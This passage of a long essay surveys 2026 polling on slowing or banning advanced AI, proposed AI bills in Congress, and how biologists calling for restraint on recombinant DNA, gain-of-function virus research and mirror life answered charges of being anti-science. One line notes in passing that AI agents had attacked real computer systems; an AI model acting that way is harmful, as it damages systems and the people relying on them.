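| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour |

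Sponsorship can't explain the whole pattern. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) includes a 2023 survey in which 72 per cent of voters already wanted to slow AI down.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives people are offered. In the 2025 poll, 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI". Another 34 per cent or so would allow it only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. If pollsters ask only whether people oppose companies building such a system, they count the two groups together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.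 So the institute's conditional prohibition probably has far more support than a permanent ban.

### Wanting it slower and liking it

The polls show that many people who want AI restrained also like what it can do. In Annenberg's survey, 63 per cent of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 per cent of adults expected AI to help medical research and 16 per cent expected it to do harm there, so when Amodei opens an essay with cures, he is appealing to a belief most voters already hold.

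*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. At least three in ten must therefore have said both.

Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in early spring and early summer of 2026. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, but respondents did not become more pessimistic about AI. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

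The stereotype of the Luddite who doesn't understand machines also fits badly. In a 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette quizzed people on what AI could already do. Among those with high scores, 79 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. Gallup found that Americans had become less positive about AI in 2026, young adults most of all.

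### How much it matters to them

Voters can support a policy for years without caring enough to reward a politician for it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who favours AI regulation. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues respondents cared about.

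According to Johnston, polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's salience, meaning how much the public cares about it as an issue, rose more in a single week that month than in the year before. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* describes Blue Rose as a Democratic pollster. Johnston gives no figures, so the rise may have been large, or it may only have exceeded a small rise the year before. AI may also still rank low among the public's concerns.

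The September backlash against safety advocates came at about the same time, and Republicans were the group most likely to find it persuasive. In a poll reported by YouGov (2026) in early summer, 66 per cent of Republicans and 71 per cent of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's poll, taken ten days after Trump called the danger a hoax, the figures were 54 and 76 per cent, a gap of 22 points.

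Trump's attack might have caused this, but the two pollsters recruit people differently, and Annenberg had already found a 22-point gap on regulation in June and July. Even if the attack did move Republicans, it was mostly about an alleged conspiracy, not hostility to technology. After two weeks of it, more than half of Republicans still wanted AI to go slower.

### Experiments on warnings and radicals

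In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to see headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, which separates the effect of the headlines from that of other news. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them more throughout. This is evidence against the fear that alarming language crowds out other concerns. The experiments did not test how people react when a critic calls the person giving the warning a Luddite.

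Research on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing helps or harms its moderates, comes closer to answering this question. Steven Byrnes feared the harm. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect on 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate. They kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied that of the radical group. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by contrast. Radical demands alone did not increase support.

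Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The change is small, and because the study had no comparison group, something other than the protests may have caused some of it.

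Extreme tactics seem to hurt the people who use them. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in six experiments that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them, because bystanders identified less with the protesters. If these results carry over to AI, PauseAI has good reason to keep its own members within the law but less reason to fear that StopAI's blockades will ruin PauseAI's reputation. Peacefully demanding a ban may do little to help or hurt campaigners who want pacing, since the demand alone made little difference in the experiments.

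None of these studies isolates the anti-technology label. One that did could show everyone the same call for slower AI from the same engineer, and then divide them into four groups:

- One group reads nothing more.
- Another reads a critic who says a slowdown would help China.
- Another reads a critic who calls the engineer a Luddite who has always opposed progress.
- The last group reads the Luddite charge, followed by the engineer's reply that she loves technology and has built it all her life.

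The difference in support between the Luddite group and the group with no critic would measure the damage from the label. The group that reads about China would show whether any criticism does as much damage, and the last group would show whether the usual reply undoes it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all. They should first ask participants how they feel about technology in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulation, similarly begins by asking whether AI is an opportunity or a risk on a seven-point scale. Because participants would read the label only once, the experiment would still tell us little about the effect of hearing it for twenty years.

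### The midterm elections

Many candidates in the November 2026 midterms guessed that voters would welcome calls for AI regulation. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety rules had done well, but it did not think AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. When one party wins so easily, a group can build a good record by backing that party's candidates, whatever voters think of the group's cause. Pollsters disagreed about whether AI helped the Democrats. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant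 advantage for them in September, while AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

Candidates targeted by industry money did not always win. Alex Bores, one of the main targets, lost his bid for Congress, though we can't tell from a single defeat whether the attacks caused it. Overall, the results give little support to the idea that voters punish candidates for wanting to restrain AI. They also don't show that voters would reward a campaign about superintelligence, because few candidates ran one.

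### What lawmakers have proposed

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward proposals that would have been hard to imagine in 2022. None is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
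- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The speed limit in the SAFE AI Act makes pacing a legal requirement, and the evaluators resemble those Amodei asked for. Sanders and Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It would also require the United States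 to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

Strong bills may still fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's image. Any of them would need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. When the House considered an earlier AI bill in June, Hashim predicted in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that Democrats would oppose it because they didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms.

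### Engineers, funders and officials

Before 2023, the advocates who worried about looking like Luddites were mostly worried about how they looked to AI researchers. The label may still matter more among researchers than among voters. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 52 per cent of AI workers supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group it singled out. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so many must have agreed to both. The 52 per cent figure is also imprecise, because a general survey of 2,000 adults reaches few AI workers.

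Engineers may also keep quiet about views they hold. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82 per cent of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. Goffman's account of stigma would predict this behaviour, though an engineer who delays a product may instead be afraid of seeming slow or disloyal. The number of employees who signed the July statement on pacing suggests that the fear weakens when they act together.

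Funders are harder to study because there are few of them and they seldom explain their rejections. AI safety funding has come largely from people who made fortunes in technology. They would plausibly avoid a group that seemed to despise their industry, but this remains a guess without records of the grants they refused.

Officials have mostly used labels other than "anti-technology" against one another. Democrats called the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. "China First" is an accusation of helping a rival, which a politician can't answer by professing a love of technology. In his later bill, Sanders at least tries to answer it with a provision directing the government to seek a ban that would also bind China.

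## How did biologists who called for restraint handle the same charge?

Biologists have had a similar argument three times since the 1970s, each over research that some of them feared could start an unstoppable outbreak. Critics called their opponents hysterical, alarmist or hostile to science, but seldom Luddites, because most of the people who wanted limits were scientists. The first dispute led to the Asilomar conference, which AI researchers later took as a model. One of the conference's harshest critics had signed the original warning.

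### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to copy it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of them feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or even cancer.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already dropped one of his own experiments after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him in 1971 to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack calling the state of the field a "pre-Hiroshima condition". The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled in a 1975 interview that most of the early researchers were biochemists or molecular biologists who didn't know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves, let alone the public. The interview appears in Sheldon Krimsky's history of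 the dispute, which *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) draws on. By 1973 the technique had become easy to use, and colleagues kept telephoning Berg for materials. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he found that some had planned a "horror experiment" without thinking about it at all.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other involved DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The eleven signatories wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They asked for caution, but not a halt, in work with animal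 DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause might end some worthwhile experiments. Several were giving up work of their own. David Baltimore set aside studies of polio that used the new technique. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had made the technique easy to use, decided to sign together, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November, during the pause, so they did not give up its commercial future.

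Every researcher observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They argued for three days about risks that nobody could measure. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers stayed up most of that night writing a statement. The next morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone agreed. Only four or five people opposed the statement as a whole, including Cohen, who objected to voting on words he had not seen.

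The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) opens by praising the technique, which the organisers expected to "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology". They recommended that most work resume under one of four levels of protection, ranging from ordinary laboratory hygiene to a sealed laboratory with airlocks and compulsory showers. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait because no existing laboratory was safe enough for them. The organisers expected to start with strict rules and change them as they learned more.

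The NIH adopted the recommendations as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. For riskier work, the guidelines required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of culture can hold a billion bacteria, so a small spill might still leave ten survivors. Researchers therefore needed sealed rooms too.

### Who was hysterical?

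James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. At Asilomar he called for ending the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Distillations reports that he thought himself a "jackass" for signing. He later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of".

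Watson was even ruder about people who still opposed the research. *Doomsday*, a Time magazine story from the height of the dispute, quotes him calling them "kooks", "shits" and "incompetents". Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist so sure of the technique that he offered to drink recombinant DNA, came very close to the anti-technology charge when he said that people who warned of a runaway germ "are either hysterics or are trying to wreck a whole new field of research".

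Some of the people he had in mind did have objections that went beyond a few experiments. George Wald, another Nobel laureate, supported efforts to ban the research at Harvard and MIT, and argued that society could fight cancer better by removing its causes from the environment. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at Caltech and had attended Asilomar, feared the consequences of breaching the natural barrier between species. Both men knew biology, so "incompetents" was a poor description of them.

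The dispute reached the public through Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Alfred Vellucci, the city's mayor, asked reporters whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream" and called a hearing for 23 June 1976. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also set up a review board of residents, who included a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

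The board visited the laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. It then recommended letting the research continue under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. The council agreed unanimously in February 1977, and according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, even Vellucci voted in favour. The board's laypeople had reached much the same conclusion as the experts, although scientists had feared that a frightened public would shut the field down. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credits the hearing with helping Cambridge become a world centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the industry anyway, but the city's rules evidently did not drive it away.

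Berg worried more about Congress than about Cambridge. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, including one with prison terms for violators. Berg toured the country to oppose such laws, and told Congress that controlling "the content and methods of scientific enquiry" would discourage young scientists from entering the field. In March 1977 he appeared on television against Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who thought the real question was whether to do the research at all. Berg dismissed Signer's arguments as "facetious".

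So Berg answered the charge of hysteria by showing that he also opposed the people Watson was attacking. Gieryn would have called this boundary work. Berg had asked whether the research was safe, and he put Signer's question about its purpose outside the scientific debate. His position was consistent, because he had always meant the pause to be temporary and the rules to change. But the public campaign was partly his own doing, and he found it painful. He told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and when the television interviewer asked whether he would do it all again, he said he did not know.

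The fear faded as evidence accumulated. In 1978 Berg drafted but never published a new letter noting that researchers had seen no sign of harm in more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA. The bills failed, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980. Distillations dates the end of mandatory rules to 1981. That seems too simple, since Fredrickson, who ran the NIH through most of the dispute, wrote ten years later that parts of the Asilomar consensus still governed the technology's public and private use. On the same day in October 1980, Berg learned that he had won a Nobel Prize, and shares in Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded to sell products of the technique, doubled on their first day of trading.

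The later absence of accidents let Watson claim that he had been right, but Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the conference by it, because the participants could not have foreseen it. A seven-month pause was a modest precaution for people who could not rule out an epidemic. A fairer criticism is that the rules lasted too long. Biologists were already arguing at a 1977 meeting that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the NIH took another year and a half to act.

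### What Asilomar left out

Historians have mostly made the opposite criticism of Asilomar, that its organisers were too cautious about which dangers they discussed. Opening the conference, Baltimore called recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled the subject off the agenda. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with the technique. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how one working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses. Tapes studied by the historian Susan Wright show participants repeatedly trying to add that some experiments were too dangerous ever to perform. Berg reworded this to say only that they were too dangerous with the kinds of containment "available today".

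The organisers also left out most of the people who disagreed with them about who should decide. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking for a longer moratorium and a role for the public. Brenner said most participants read it and threw it away. No member attended, and one explained that being the only left-winger among 150 people would have been a "set-up". Peterson describes a wider split at the time between radicals, who wanted the public to help choose what scientists studied, and reformists, who wanted scientists to take the lead because they had the expertise. The reformists ran Asilomar, where Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, told them they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments" because that was a decision for society.

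Wright thinks the narrow agenda was deliberate. In an email that Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes, she calls the conference "an inherently political event", meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. In her view, the organisers therefore had to exclude "the most fundamental questions" about military, industrial and medical uses. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks the conference's main legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any of its rules.

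Some of the organisers came close to agreeing. When many of them returned to Asilomar 25 years later, the consensus was that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because they had limited it to safety, according to a participant's essay in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). They were probably right that 150 quarrelsome scientists could not have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering at one short meeting. But the narrow agenda also served their interests by keeping the decision in their own hands. Leaving out biological weapons probably made little practical difference, since even the 1972 convention against them did not stop the Soviet programme. Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) reports that these weapons were on the agenda of a 50th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar.

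### Making dangerous viruses more contagious

The next dispute began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as substitutes for people. They hoped to learn which natural changes in the virus should alarm health officials. Critics feared that a new version might escape, or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon.

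People call these experiments "gain-of-function" research. The term is misleading because it covers any change that gives an organism a new ability, and most such changes are harmless. The dispute was about the small share of experiments that could make a dangerous virus deadlier or more contagious.

In December 2011, an American government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. They mainly wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and the precautions they took, though the pause resembled Berg's moratorium. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them that year. The virologists Peter Palese and Taia Wang defended the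 research in an article with the phrase "facts, not fear" in its title.

The fear came back in the summer of 2014, after accidents at some of the most trusted laboratories in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 14 July, a group of scientists and policy specialists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called themselves the Cambridge Working Group. They wanted researchers to stop creating new viruses that could cause a pandemic until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. They proposed starting with a modern version of Asilomar. One member, the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts, had attended the original conference.

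Their opponents formed a group called Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka. Its members said that researchers could study dangerous viruses safely, and that good laboratories and training protected people better than limits on the kinds of experiments allowed. The argument was reasonable, but the name implied that anyone who disagreed was against science.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a leader of the Cambridge group, answered mainly by proposing safer research and estimating the risks. He and Alison Galvani, an epidemiologist at Yale, argued that safer kinds of flu research would do more to produce vaccines and treatments. With Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, he used the accident records of high-security laboratories to estimate that a year of such experiments in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic.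 If ten laboratories did the work for ten years, the chance would be roughly 1 to 10 per cent. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory's extra precautions made the real risk so small that nobody should expect such an accident in billions of years.

Estimates that far apart cannot both be useful. Fouchier multiplied the failure probabilities of many safeguards as if they were independent, but the accidents of 2014 suggested that people who ignore one precaution may ignore others. Lipsitch assumed that an unusually careful laboratory is as accident-prone as an average one. Still, a critic who publishes an estimate gives opponents something to correct, and an estimate is much harder to dismiss as hysteria than a general warning.

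In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered some work that few people considered dangerous, and the NIH soon exempted several projects. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after a long risk assessment, and introduced a special review for experiments that might create a pandemic virus. So the critics got nearly everything they asked for, though Lipsitch and Inglesby later objected that officials kept the reviews secret.

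### After Covid-19

Covid-19 gave the critics a much larger audience, but for a while anyone who raised the possibility of a laboratory accident risked being called a conspiracy theorist. The virus appeared in Wuhan, where a laboratory studied related viruses, partly with American money. In February 2020, 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" that it did not have a natural origin in a letter in *The Lancet*. In May 2021 Lipsitch and 17 other scientists wrote in *Science* that an accident and a natural origin were both still possible and that both deserved a proper investigation. This made the question respectable again, but by early 2025 American intelligence agencies were still divided, and most of those that favoured an accident had low confidence in their judgement.

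The case for limiting such experiments did not depend on where Covid-19 came from. A laboratory could cause a future pandemic even if Covid-19 came from an animal, and most virology would be safe even if Covid-19 came from a laboratory. But many people treated the dispute over its origin as a test of whether the critics had been right. Republicans took up the critics' cause, while strangers accused and threatened many virologists. In 2023 more than 150 virologists published a plea for rational discussion, complaining that people had confused legitimate questions about safety with speculation about the pandemic's origin. The critics gained powerful allies but became less persuasive to the researchers whose work they wanted to change.

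President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 shows how this can affect policy. He ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and paused it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order replaced a stricter review system, designed by the Biden administration, that was about to take effect. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the new policy in September 2025. Meanwhile, *Nature* reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The Cambridge group had worried about new pandemic viruses, whereas tuberculosis is an old bacterial disease that kills more than a million people a year.

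### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things use only one form of each. In all known life, DNA is right-handed and proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and evolution cannot produce one from existing life.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. Most natural predators of bacteria could not attack it either. The 38 scientists could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species,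 including humans.

Some of them had seen creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. The group wrote that most of its members were sceptical of the danger at first. It also included Inglesby and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who had both helped found the Cambridge Working Group ten years earlier.

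They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted controls on a few key components and suggested monitoring purchases of some materials. They would change their minds only if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

This is a much stricter request than Berg's. The Asilomar scientists thought weakened bacteria would let most work go ahead, and the Foresight Institute later proposed that self-copying machines should depend on an artificial "vitamin". Adamala and colleagues rejected such safeguards for mirror bacteria because evolution or human error might defeat them, and because once anyone had built a weakened mirror bacterium, someone else could remove the safeguards fairly easily. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could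 distribute them throughout the living world.

The scientists were just as explicit about which research should continue. Mirror-image molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. The group recommended no new restrictions on that work. It also wanted most research on synthetic cells, which scientists are trying to build from non-living parts, to continue. With these exemptions, the ban would give up much less, because the group could think of few benefits of mirror bacteria that people could not get another way.

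The objections have been milder than Watson's. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. He has a point, since nobody in 1947 could list all the uses of a transistor, and mirror bacteria may also have unforeseen uses. But people could deal with computer crime after it appeared, while a mirror bacterium that had spread through the soil might be impossible to remove.

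Ellington also objected to the timing. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates that mirror life is 10 to 50 years away and quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, saying it is "probably quite some ways" off. Two other signatories estimate 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life Addressing Potential Biothreat*. They regard the distance as an advantage. A ban now would close few laboratories and bankrupt no companies, so it has few determined opponents. The disadvantage is that the group is asking people to act on a danger it cannot demonstrate.

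Some of the authors shared their critics' worry about public fear. In Stanford's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024), one co-author was concerned that the warning could "add to a sense of fear related to biotechnology", but thought it better to discuss such fears openly than to leave them unspoken.

Since then, the debate has mostly been about which research to restrict. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror organism, but disagreed about how much of the work that might lead to one should stop. Some chemists feared that limits meant for bacteria would also restrict work on molecules they hoped to use as medicines. That year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the dangers it considered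 in setting its Doomsday Clock, and complained that the world still had no plan for it.

### How the biologists defended themselves

The three groups used similar methods to show that they were not against science.

| Warning | What researchers should stop | When they could resume | Nearby research the group supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | After better evaluation of the hazards, or better containment | Most other work with DNA |
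| Cambridge Working Group, 2014 | Creating new viruses that could cause a pandemic | After a credible assessment of risks and benefits | Safer research on the same diseases |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Work aimed at creating mirror organisms | If compelling evidence showed they were not extraordinarily dangerous | Mirror molecules and most synthetic cells |

A warning from inside a field is most convincing when the people giving it have something to lose. Baltimore and Adamala stopped some of their own work. Most members of the Cambridge Working Group did not make pandemic viruses, so they were asking other people to stop, and those people formed an organisation to resist them. This may explain why the accusation of being against science was more prominent in 2014 than in 2024, but the much greater number of existing projects, grants and careers at stake in 2014 would explain it equally well.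 Giving up their own work also protects scientists only from the charge of hostility. Watson never suggested that Berg hated biology, but he thought that both of them had panicked.

A narrow request requires people to give up less, and lets those making it say truthfully that they support nearly everything else. But it is hard to keep narrow once others take it up. Berg's request covered two types of experiment. Within two years Vellucci was invoking Frankenstein, and 16 bills in Congress followed. Concern about a few flu experiments led to a category of research that could include tuberculosis. Berg fought each extension in public, and lost years of research doing so, but he helped keep the rules close to what he had asked for. The critics of virus research had less control because politicians had adopted the cause for their own reasons.

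Stating in advance when work may resume shows that a pause is not a disguised ban, but only if someone can find out whether the condition has been met. In 1975 biologists could learn about the risks by doing the milder experiments first, under protection, which led to Berg's 250 harmless studies. A government could also commission the assessment the Cambridge group asked for, though that assessment did not end the disagreement. The risks of mirror life are harder to test, because the most direct test would be to build the organism. Adamala and colleagues therefore propose studying how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. If immune systems handled those molecules well, that would be a reason to reconsider the ban. If nobody ever finds such evidence, the ban will be permanent in practice, and critics will be entitled to treat it as permanent.

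These scientists could easily support related research because they were already doing it. The Stanford co-author, who sees "no future for bioengineering that doesn't include the routine building of entire cells", is clearly not hostile to technology. But Adamala and colleagues expect that once scientists can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, they could build a mirror one in the same way from mirror parts. The research the group wants to protect will therefore make mirror bacteria easier to build, and the group relies on controlling a few of the last steps to prevent that. If those controls fail, the group will have to choose between a wider ban, which would include work they value, and a danger they consider unacceptable.

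## What explains the differences between biology and AI?

Biologists who asked for a halt usually got one, at least for a time, but no leading AI laboratory stopped when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023. Critics accused biologists of hysteria or of wrecking a field, but called AI risk advocates Luddites for years before accusations about money and motives became more common.

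The table lists features that might explain the difference.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Virus research, 2014 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | Scientists in the field | Mostly scientists in nearby fields | Scientists, some of whom had hoped to build it | Academics, campaigners and later company heads |
| Target | Two types of experiment | New viruses that could cause a pandemic | One kind of organism | The most powerful general systems |
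| Another route to the benefits | Partly | Disputed | Mostly | Disputed |
| Who paid for the work | Mainly government | Mainly government | Research funders | Companies and investors |
| Commercial value at stake | Small but growing | Little | Little | Very large |
| Harm already shown | None | Laboratory accidents, but no outbreak from this work | None | Damaging incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Stated end to the halt | Better evaluation or containment | A credible risk assessment | Compelling evidence of safety | Six months or more, in the 2023 letter |

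### Insiders get insulted too

Katja Grace studied the first case in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), years before she argued for slowing AI. She asked whether the biologists of 1975 had faced the same difficulties as people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. In several ways they had. The danger was new, nobody had a good method for estimating it, and a serious mistake might have been too harmful to learn from. But leading scientists headed the effort in biology, and they worried about experiments people could already do. In 2015 AI risk advocates had few leading AI researchers on their side and were preparing for something many years away.

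By 2026 both gaps had narrowed. Hinton and Bengio had joined the warnings, the heads of four leading companies wanted to pace the development of frontier AI, and AI agents had attacked real computer systems. The company heads' credentials did not protect them from attack when David Sacks accused them of wanting a cartel. Bill Joy's long career in computing had not protected him in 2000 either, though he was also asking geneticists and nanotechnologists, who worked outside his field, to stop.

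Credentials seem to change the accusation more than they prevent it. Opponents can say that an outsider who warns about a technology doesn't understand it or dislikes it. Those charges plainly don't fit an insider, so opponents say that he has panicked, as Watson said of Berg, or has something to sell. The scientists who criticized virus research mostly did not make pandemic viruses themselves, and their opponents accused them of spreading fear.

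Warnings often come from people who are close enough to the work to understand it but have little of their own to lose. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed researchers calling their own experiments safe while worrying about other people's. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call first made Berg hesitate, described a "shade" that comes down over the eyes, and thought he would probably have talked himself out of his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

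### What it costs to stop

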